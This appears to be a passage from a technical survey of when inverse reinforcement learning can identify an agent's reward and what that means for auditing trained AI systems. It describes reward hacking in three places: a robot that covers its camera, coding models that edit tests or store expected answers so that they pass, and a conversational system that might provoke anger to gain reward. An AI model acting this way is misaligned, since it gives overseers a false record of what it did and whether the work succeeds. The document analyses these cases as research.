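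Cao and colleagues found that this argument fails when the agent has too few actions, because equal averages then don't imply equal values. With only one action, for example, an environment can be decomposable although the agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues' corrected condition is that the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank |S| − 1. If a state-only reward explains the policy, the observer can identify it up to a constant if and only if this condition holds. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition applies to two agents who share an environment but have different discounts.

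The training room also fails this test, with a rank of 1 instead of 2, because no action affects the chance of entering K. The outcome reward and the sensor reward are both functions of the state, so the assumption is consistent with both.

The low-shelf room shows why the correction matters. The robot can reach D, C and K from D, so all the room's states have links, but with two actions the rank is still 1. The robot's behaviour separates the outcome reward from the sensor reward, but it can't rule out a reward of −1.8 for each step that begins in D, 1.61 in C and 0.2 in K. Under this reward, always cleaning is worth 8.70 and covering is worth 0, just as under the outcome reward. If the brush then wears down until cleaning works one time in ten, always cleaning is worth −1.84, so a robot with this reward covers the camera.

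A third action, "wait", would raise the rank to the required 2, because the three actions would lead from D to three possible next states with independent probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that decomposability is enough whenever the dynamics are deterministic or the agent has as many independent actions in each state as there are possible next states. One room can then identify a state-only reward if the camera is within reach there, whereas a reward on states and actions needs at least two rooms.

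An observer can also find out that the assumption is false. In C, both actions have the same effect, so a soft-optimal robot with a state-only reward takes each action half the time. If the robot chose "clean" 70 per cent of the time on a clean floor, no state-only reward could explain its behaviour.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues turned the idea into a method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). One network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's moves from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to produce moves that pass for the expert's. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert has the form

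exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)),

where f is the learned reward. If f can depend freely on the state and the action, the best f is log π(a | s) for the expert's policy, the short-sighted reward that merely restates the behaviour. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h absorbs the shaping, which leaves g as the reward to use elsewhere. In a deterministic, decomposable environment where the true reward depends only on the state, g matches the true reward and h matches the value function, each up to a constant.

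They tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. After training, the gap in the maze wall moved from the left side to the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, then had to do so with two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
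| Optimising the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copying the expert's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Earlier adversarial method, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |

With the state-only reward, AIRL came close to the best possible score in the maze. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that did not appear in the demonstrations. The restriction did not help the earlier method, which evaluated whole runs at once and performed poorly even on the original tasks. It also lowered AIRL's performance when nothing changed after training. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions.

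These tests changed how the agent could reach its goal, but gave it no way to appear to have reached the goal without actually doing so. In the training room, no run visits state K, so AIRL's value for g(K) would be whatever its network happens to output there.

Fu and colleagues also argue that a reward can work under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. In their example, an agent chooses between an action that leads to a good state, worth 1, and one that leads to a bad state, worth −1. A reward of 1 for choosing the first action explains the same behaviour, but if the actions swap destinations, an agent maximising this reward goes to the bad state every time. The reward in this example depends on the state and action. For rewards that can also depend on the next state, the claim is too strong, because a shaped version of a state-only reward also works under all dynamics.

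### Learning from a deadline

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies a different assumption, that the task ends after a fixed number of steps and the reward, which may depend on the action, stays the same throughout. A soft-optimal agent behaves differently as the deadline approaches, and this change can separate immediate rewards from future ones.

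In the training room with λ = 1, a robot with the outcome reward cleans 60 per cent of the time when one step remains and 66 per cent when two remain. The logarithm of the ratio of cleaning to covering is 0.4 with one step left, which is the immediate advantage of cleaning, and 0.68 with two. The extra 0.28 reflects how much better it is to spend the last step in C than in D. From this, an observer can calculate that a step in C earns exactly 1 more than an idle step in D. The observer can't calculate this from behaviour without a deadline unless they also restrict how the reward depends on the action.

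Kim and colleagues worked with deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. Suppose the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has enough independent actions. Then any deadline of at least d + 1 steps identifies the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues also prove that no deadline is enough if some state can't be reached from the start, so this method can't determine the reward for K either.

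### Known features

Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves only the weights to learn. Rolland and colleagues adapted their rank condition for two experts to this assumption by adding the features to the matrix. With d linearly independent features, the rank must be 2|S| + d − 1 if some weighted sum of the features is constant across all states and actions. If no such sum exists, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly, with no unknown constant.

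Assuming that the reward is built from known features can make it identifiable when adding more experts cannot. In the economic model of an investing firm, the firm's actions don't affect productivity, so an unrestricted reward is never identifiable. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The rank rose to the required 2 × 400 + 3 = 803, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

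For the cleaning robot, let w₁ be the weight on "floor is clean" and w₂ the weight on "camera shows clean". Arriving in C earns w₁ + w₂, and arriving in K earns w₂. The two features are equal in every state the robot can reach in training, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose the sum is 1. On the low shelf, always cleaning is worth 8.70 however the sum is split, while covering is worth 10w₂. A robot with the learned reward therefore covers the camera if w₂ exceeds about 0.87.

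A learning method that prefers small weights would give each feature a weight of 0.5, and its robot would clean. But that robot would cover the camera in a room where cleaning works less than one time in eleven, because always cleaning is then worth less than 5. The designer could remove the ambiguity by leaving "camera shows clean" off the list of features. The reward would then be identifiable under the theorem, but the sensor reward would have been ruled out by the designer rather than by the robot's behaviour.

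### Preparing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that several rewards may fit and ask how much harm the remaining uncertainty can do. They call the rewards that fit the data the feasible set. For each intended use they define a loss, such as the regret of a policy in a new environment, and choose whatever has the smallest loss under the least favourable reward in the set:

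minimise over x the maximum over feasible r of loss(r, x).

The resulting number, which they call the uninformativeness of the data for that use, measures how far an ambiguity is from benign. When it is zero, one choice is right for every feasible reward. Before deployment, a designer can check whether the number is below the loss they can tolerate.

On the low shelf, with only the outcome and sensor rewards left, the regrets are as follows.

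| Policy | Regret if the outcome reward is true | Regret if the sensor reward is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Cover at once | 8.70 | 0 | 8.70 |
| Choose at the start: clean with probability 0.87, otherwise cover | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The rule ranks cleaning above the other simple policy. If the robot is allowed to choose at random, the rule has it cover the camera 13 per cent of the time, in case the sensor reward is the true one.

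The preference for cleaning comes entirely from the sizes of the possible losses, so it is not evidence that the outcome reward is the true one. If cleaning worked less than one time in eleven in the new room, covering would have the smaller worst-case regret, even though the demonstrations from the training room would be the same.

The result also depends on which rewards the observer allows. Suppose the demonstrator was an optimal agent, and the observer allows every reward that gives between 0 and 1 for arriving in each state and makes cleaning optimal in training. One such reward gives 1 for K and 0 for C and D, so cleaning has a regret of 10. Another gives 1 for C and D and 0 for K, so covering has a regret of 10. Cleaning and covering now have the same worst-case regret, so the rule no longer selects cleaning over covering. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, every policy's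 worst-case regret would be infinite.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, has the narrower use of estimating how much better one policy is than another. They prove bounds on the data and computation it needs. In the camera room, cleaning beats covering by 8.70 under the outcome reward but loses by 1.30 under the sensor reward. The most robust estimate is the midpoint, an advantage of 3.70 for cleaning, which can be wrong by up to 5.

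### Averaging over the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the worst-case rule can be too cautious and hard to compute. Most IRL methods go to the other extreme and pick any reward that fits, which works only if that reward happens to be a good one. As a compromise, they propose minimising the average regret over a bounded part of the feasible set.

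A designer can minimise average regret over the candidate rewards by planning with their average, or centroid. A policy's regret is the best attainable value minus the policy's own value. The best attainable value doesn't depend on which policy the designer chooses, so minimising average regret means maximising the policy's average value. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, its average over the candidates equals its value under the centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for the centroid under three models of behaviour, including optimal and soft-optimal agents, and prove that their algorithm can estimate it efficiently from recorded demonstrations.

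If the outcome and sensor rewards are equally likely, their average gives 1 for C and 0.5 for K. Covering is worth 5, so the robot cleans. The robot covers only if the probability of the sensor reward is above 0.87, the same threshold as before, because averaging the two rewards amounts to choosing weights for the two features.

Much then depends on the prior, the weight the average gives each candidate reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed limits usually favors some policies over others. The favored policies are optimal under a larger share of those rewards, so the prior implies that an expert is more likely to demonstrate them. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make every policy the expert might demonstrate equally likely.

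Neutrality between demonstrated policies still leaves the reward in K undetermined. If all the rewards between 0 and 1 in the worst-case example have equal weight, seeing the robot clean shows that C is at least as good as D, which moves their average rewards to 2/3 and 1/3. The average for K stays at its prior value of 1/2. On the low shelf, cleaning is worth 6.23 and covering 5, so the robot cleans, but it still ranks a covered camera (1/2) above a dirty floor in plain view (1/3).

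### Preferring simple rewards

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) chooses among the candidate rewards by simplicity. It studies tasks with a deadline in which the reward may change over time, so the ambiguity includes one free number per state at every time step. One of its rules is to pick the reward that changes least often, which relaxes Kim and colleagues' assumption that the reward never changes.

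Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain, then starts a new stretch before it, and continues until it reaches the beginning. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and runs in polynomial time. The other rule is to choose a reward that combines as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. An exact search is hard, so they solve an easier, convex version. In several simulated grids, the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods.

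Neither rule separates the outcome reward from the sensor reward. Both rewards stay constant over time, and each needs only one feature.

If we prefer rewards with few non-zero entries, our choice depends on whether the designer describes the task as rewarding cleanliness or punishing dirt. When the task rewards cleanliness, the outcome reward is non-zero only in C, while the sensor reward is non-zero in C and K, so we would choose the outcome reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns this into a task that punishes dirt, without changing behaviour. The outcome reward is then −1 in D and K, while the sensor reward is −1 only in D, so we would choose the sensor reward.

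### Learning with the new environment in view

When the designer already knows where the robot will work, data from that environment can help estimate the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining demonstrations from one environment with transitions from another. The modular method estimates the reward first, then plans as if that estimate were correct. The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together.

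The coupled method solves a minimax problem. It chooses value functions for both environments to minimize the largest violation of the Bellman equations, as measured by a second set of functions. Hao and colleagues prove that a small error in solving the first environment's equation proportionally changes the modular method's answer. In the coupled method, this effect cancels. Both methods still have errors from limited data on the dynamics. Hao and colleagues also bound the regret of the resulting policy, and experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

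With unlimited data, however, the two methods give the same answer. Neither reduces the ambiguity, because Hao and colleagues remove it at the start with a normalisation. The observer picks a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and assumes that

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), where the sum is over actions.

This supplies the one number per state that behaviour does not determine. If μ chooses each action half the time in the camera room, setting g to 0.2 in D, 1 in C and 0 in K gives the outcome reward in its state-and-action form. Changing g(K) to 1 gives the sensor reward.

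Setting g to zero everywhere is a common convention. It would give the robot 0.71 for each attempt at cleaning a dirty floor, −0.71 for each attempt at covering the camera, and nothing for a clean floor. In the training room, any of these choices of g leads to the same behaviour. In a new room, the guarantees apply to regret measured against the normalised reward, which is the true reward only if the chosen g is right.

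The coupled method's guarantee also requires the demonstrations to include the states that the new policy will visit. A soft-optimal robot on the low shelf sometimes covers the camera, so the training data don't meet this requirement.

### Pooling many demonstrators

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of other agents to fill gaps in one agent's record. The many agents share an environment but have different rewards. For example, a planner may want to predict how commuters will travel if a train line closes, though each commuter has used only a few routes.

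The method describes each agent's choices by the logarithm of how often it picks each action relative to a reference action. It assumes that, for every agent, these numbers are weighted sums of the same k patterns, where k is much smaller than the number of agents. An agent's choices in some states can then reveal its weights, which predict its choices in states that only other agents have visited. This assumption can be tested on the choices themselves, unlike an assumption about hidden rewards.

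The rewards then follow from the estimated choices and a normalisation like the one Hao and colleagues use. The slow part of the calculation runs only once per pattern instead of once per agent. This requires an approximation, which had little effect in the tests. Computing time grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.21. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times faster than one that treated each agent separately. It also recovered rewards better in states an agent hadn't visited, and its policies had less regret in new environments.

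Tran and colleagues prove error bounds that hold if every mistake the shared patterns allow is detectable from the pooled data. This doesn't require every agent to visit every state, but each agent's own record has to be enough to determine that agent's weight on each pattern.

Suppose some robots in the training room start with the camera covered and can uncover it. Those with the outcome reward would usually uncover it, and those with the sensor reward would have no reason to. The pooled data would contain both patterns. But a robot that always starts in D cleans equally often under either reward, so we can't tell from its record which pattern it would follow in K.

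## How far do these theorems apply to trained AI systems?

The cleaning robot has a reward function by assumption, but a trained AI system has none written inside it. Its developers know which score they trained it on, but the system may have learned to pursue something else, or nothing that a reward function describes well. An observer can therefore use the theory in two ways. The first is to fit a reward to the system's behaviour in order to summarise, copy or audit that behaviour. The second is to claim that the system itself pursues the fitted reward and will keep pursuing it in other settings.

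Fitting a reward requires no assumption about what happens inside the system. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward for any policy that takes every action with nonzero probability, so it would produce one even for a robot that only follows habits. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that a utility function can summarise a language model's choices without identifying the internal representation behind them. The paper cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that language models' preferences were largely coherent across separately sampled choices. This is evidence that the preferences are stable, but it does not show what mechanism produces them.

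The negative results also apply to claims about what a system pursues, since we can't tell from a record that fits two goals which one the system has. But to predict that a robot with the sensor reward will cover a camera on the low shelf, we must also assume that it acts there as if it maximised the same reward as in the training room. A robot trained on the sensor reward might only have learned to scrub whenever it sees dirt, and would then keep scrubbing next to the low shelf.

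An observer can test this premise with two environments but not with one. On a clean floor, "clean" and "cover" have the same effect in both camera rooms, so a soft-optimal robot with a fixed reward must choose between them in the same proportions in both rooms. If it chose "clean" half the time in one room and 90 per cent of the time in the other, no single reward could explain both records.

Knowing the training reward doesn't replace such tests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A system can learn either goal from the same training.

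### What the theorems assume

The results in the earlier sections rest on several assumptions, and an observer of a real system may have to give up any of them.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Shaping terms can grow along a run and change behaviour, and the observer must guess the reward in states missing from the data |
| Dynamics that both the observer and the agent know | The observer mistakes a false belief for a preference |
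| Unlimited data | Rewards that perfect data would exclude still fit |
| A correct model of how behaviour follows from reward | The observer infers a wrong reward with great confidence |
| The same reward in every environment | Behaviour in one environment is no guide to the next |

Dropping the first assumption matters least, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identifiability results to continuous spaces. Limited data and unknown dynamics add to the ambiguity, so the impossibility results still hold but the transfer guarantees may fail.

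Economists call the assumption that an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that did not need this assumption because the reward was obvious. The players want to win the game, so their choices of where to serve reveal what they believe about their chances. When both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, different beliefs can explain the same behavior as a different reward. A robot with the outcome reward would also cover the camera if it believed that doing so cleaned the floor.

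Even an observer who knows the reward may be unable to predict the agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that acts as if it had a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in training. In the paper's example, the system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. An observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models make the same predictions on all the training data but different ones for these patients. One gives the treatments success rates of 20 and 80 per cent, and the other gives 80 and 40 per cent. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, so can't rule out either choice.

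Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in this kind of environment. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the blood pressure level that the drug maintains was already common in training.

### Inferring reward and rationality together

The fourth assumption in the table causes the deepest problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. It describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p.

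Without further assumptions, every reward fits the policy π, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. Four explanations of why a robot always cleans a dirty floor show how much the candidates can differ.

| Planner | Reward | What a second robot does if it maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action in the long run | The outcome reward | Cleans |
| Picks the worst action in the long run | Minus the outcome reward | Never cleans |
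| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the first robot takes, otherwise 0 | Repeats the first robot's actions |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |

Watching the robot in more rooms doesn't show whether its reward function favors clean floors. A robot that always picks the worst action under a reward function that penalizes clean floors behaves the same in every room as one that always picks the best action under a reward function that favors them.

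Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs need only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second pair needs only two more minus signs than the first, so simplicity barely distinguishes them.

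They also argue that a reasonable account of a human being is more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in the argument, because an account can be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

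People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions about the planner and the reward, combined with data, will be enough to infer what a person wants.

Suppose the observer assumes only that the cleaning robot takes better actions more often than worse ones, and equally good ones equally often. If the robot cleans 77 per cent of the time, the observer can rule out a reward of zero everywhere and the negative of the outcome reward, but not the sensor reward, because cleaning is the better action under that reward too.

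There is some evidence that better models of behaviour lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the model of behaviour from data and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Language models raise the same question of whether an action shows a preference or a mistake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the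 key. In grids with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key.

An observer could conclude that the model values keys, or that it values only the goal and is distracted by keys. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only if the agent sees its whole environment, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents, so they also examined the model's internal activations and decoded the rough positions of the agent and the goal from them. Such evidence might distinguish between explanations that behaviour can't, because the identifiability theorems cover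 only behaviour and feedback.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

For a language model that gives a single answer, the prompt x is the state and the answer y is the action. In the usual model of human comparisons, the probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference in reward, R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂). Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves this difference unchanged. Rewards of 3 and 1 for two answers to the same prompt therefore fit the comparisons as well as rewards of 103 and 101.

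An observer who studies the model's behaviour faces the same ambiguity. Developers usually train a model to maximise a reward minus β times a measure of how far it departs from the original model π₀. The best policy π then gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. An observer with access to both models' probabilities can calculate the first term if β is known. The second is the same for every answer to the prompt.

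In a task that ends after one answer, this ambiguity is potential shaping, because shaping only subtracts the prompt's potential from the score of every answer to that prompt. This doesn't change which answer is best, but it matters if someone compares scores across prompts to decide whether a model handled one better than another.

The ambiguity can also do harm in a conversation, where one answer influences the next prompt. Suppose the inferred reward contains an extra 5 for any reply to an angry message. Comparisons between replies to the same message can't reveal this, but a system that maximises total reward over a conversation could gain by making the user angry. Similarly, the reward for a jammed camera was harmless until the robot could jam it.

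### Rewards inferred from language models

Several research groups have trained language models on a known reward and then tried to recover it from the models' answers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a toxicity classifier to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that ranked the trained models' non-toxic answers above the original models' toxic ones. The inferred rewards identified toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. The larger model's inferred reward was slightly more accurate than the training classifier, so it wasn't an exact copy of the training reward. Part of the success must come from the input, which the researchers had already sorted by toxicity.

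In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and updated it in five rounds as they added data. They worked mainly on toxicity. A model trained on the distribution's average reward after the first round avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity on new prompts fell about as much as it did with the true classifier.

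Bou and colleagues take a narrower distribution as evidence of less ambiguity. However, their calculation treats the uncertainty about each feature's weight as independent of the others. In the training room, the data determine only the sum of the weights on "floor is clean" and "camera shows clean", but a calculation of this kind would still give a narrower distribution for each weight. The result would suggest less ambiguity about how the sum is split between the two weights, even though the data contain no information about the split.

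*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on a 7-billion-parameter model with five known reward models. The method learns to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains the original model's answers to the same prompt. The unknown amount for each prompt cancels in this comparison. The inferred rewards agreed with the true ones on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs of answers, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

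Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model again, using the inferred reward. GPT-4 chose the new model's answers over the first trained model's in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. A model that only imitated the first trained model's answers won 38.5 per cent of comparisons. Beigi and colleagues aim to recover a reward that explains how training changed the model, which need not be the exact training reward.

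The retraining used the same original model and training settings, so it tested the reward in the setting it came from, where the theory predicts that ambiguity does the least harm. Bou and colleagues used new prompts, but the task was still to avoid toxic language. They fitted a separate reward for helpfulness, so they didn't test whether a reward learned on one task worked on the other. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter design, fitting a model of behaviour in two domains and predicting choices in a third, but it infers beliefs rather than rewards.

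In all three studies of rewards, the "true" reward was a trained model's score, which makes it a sensor reward. Recovering that score doesn't show whether the language model pursues polite language or a high score from the classifier. To find out, researchers would have to look at how the language model behaves on texts that the classifier scores incorrectly.

### Passing the tests and writing a working program

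Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes a set of automatic tests. The sensor reward is for "the tests pass", and the outcome reward is for "the program works". The two agree only if the model can't alter the tests or write a program that passes them without working, for example by storing the expected answers. Making the test files read-only stops the model from altering the tests, but it doesn't stop the model from storing the answers.

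The difference between the two rewards doesn't depend only on the prompt, because for the same prompt they assign equal values to a working program but different values to a broken one that passes the tests. A person who knows which program works can tell the rewards apart by comparing the two programs, but someone who sees only the test report can't, just as the evaluators who saw only the camera picture couldn't.

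The two rewards can also lead to different behaviour when the tasks get harder, even if the tests stay the same. A model that maximises passed tests picks whichever method is more likely to pass, like the robot with the sensor reward and the awkward shelf. If a trick works half the time, the model programs honestly on tasks it can solve 80 per cent of the time and cheats on tasks it can solve 20 per cent of the time. An evaluation that used only easy tasks would not reveal the cheating.

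Baker and other researchers at OpenAI reported a case of this kind in 2025. Models modified the tests instead of solving the programming problem, as Beigi and colleagues describe it. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model's goal was a working program, that it correctly predicted what its edits would do and that it chose the best action for that goal. Several other explanations remain, and further experiments could help to separate them.

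| Possible explanation | Behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model pursues passed tests | It stops editing when it learns that a hidden copy of the tests decides the score |
| The model values the editing itself | It goes on editing even then |
| The model thinks the user wants different tests | It stops when the user says the tests are correct, even if editing would still raise the score |
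| The model has a habit and no stable goal | Its editing depends on small changes in the wording of the task |

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. If a model leaves the tests alone, its goal may be a working program, or it may only be passing tests. In the second case, the model may leave the tests alone because it predicts that an honest attempt is more likely to succeed, or because it has not recognised that it can edit them.

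Researchers can also try to predict behaviour in new situations without inferring a reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, starting from how developers trained an agent. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines and tests each agent in over 250 environments unlike those in its training.
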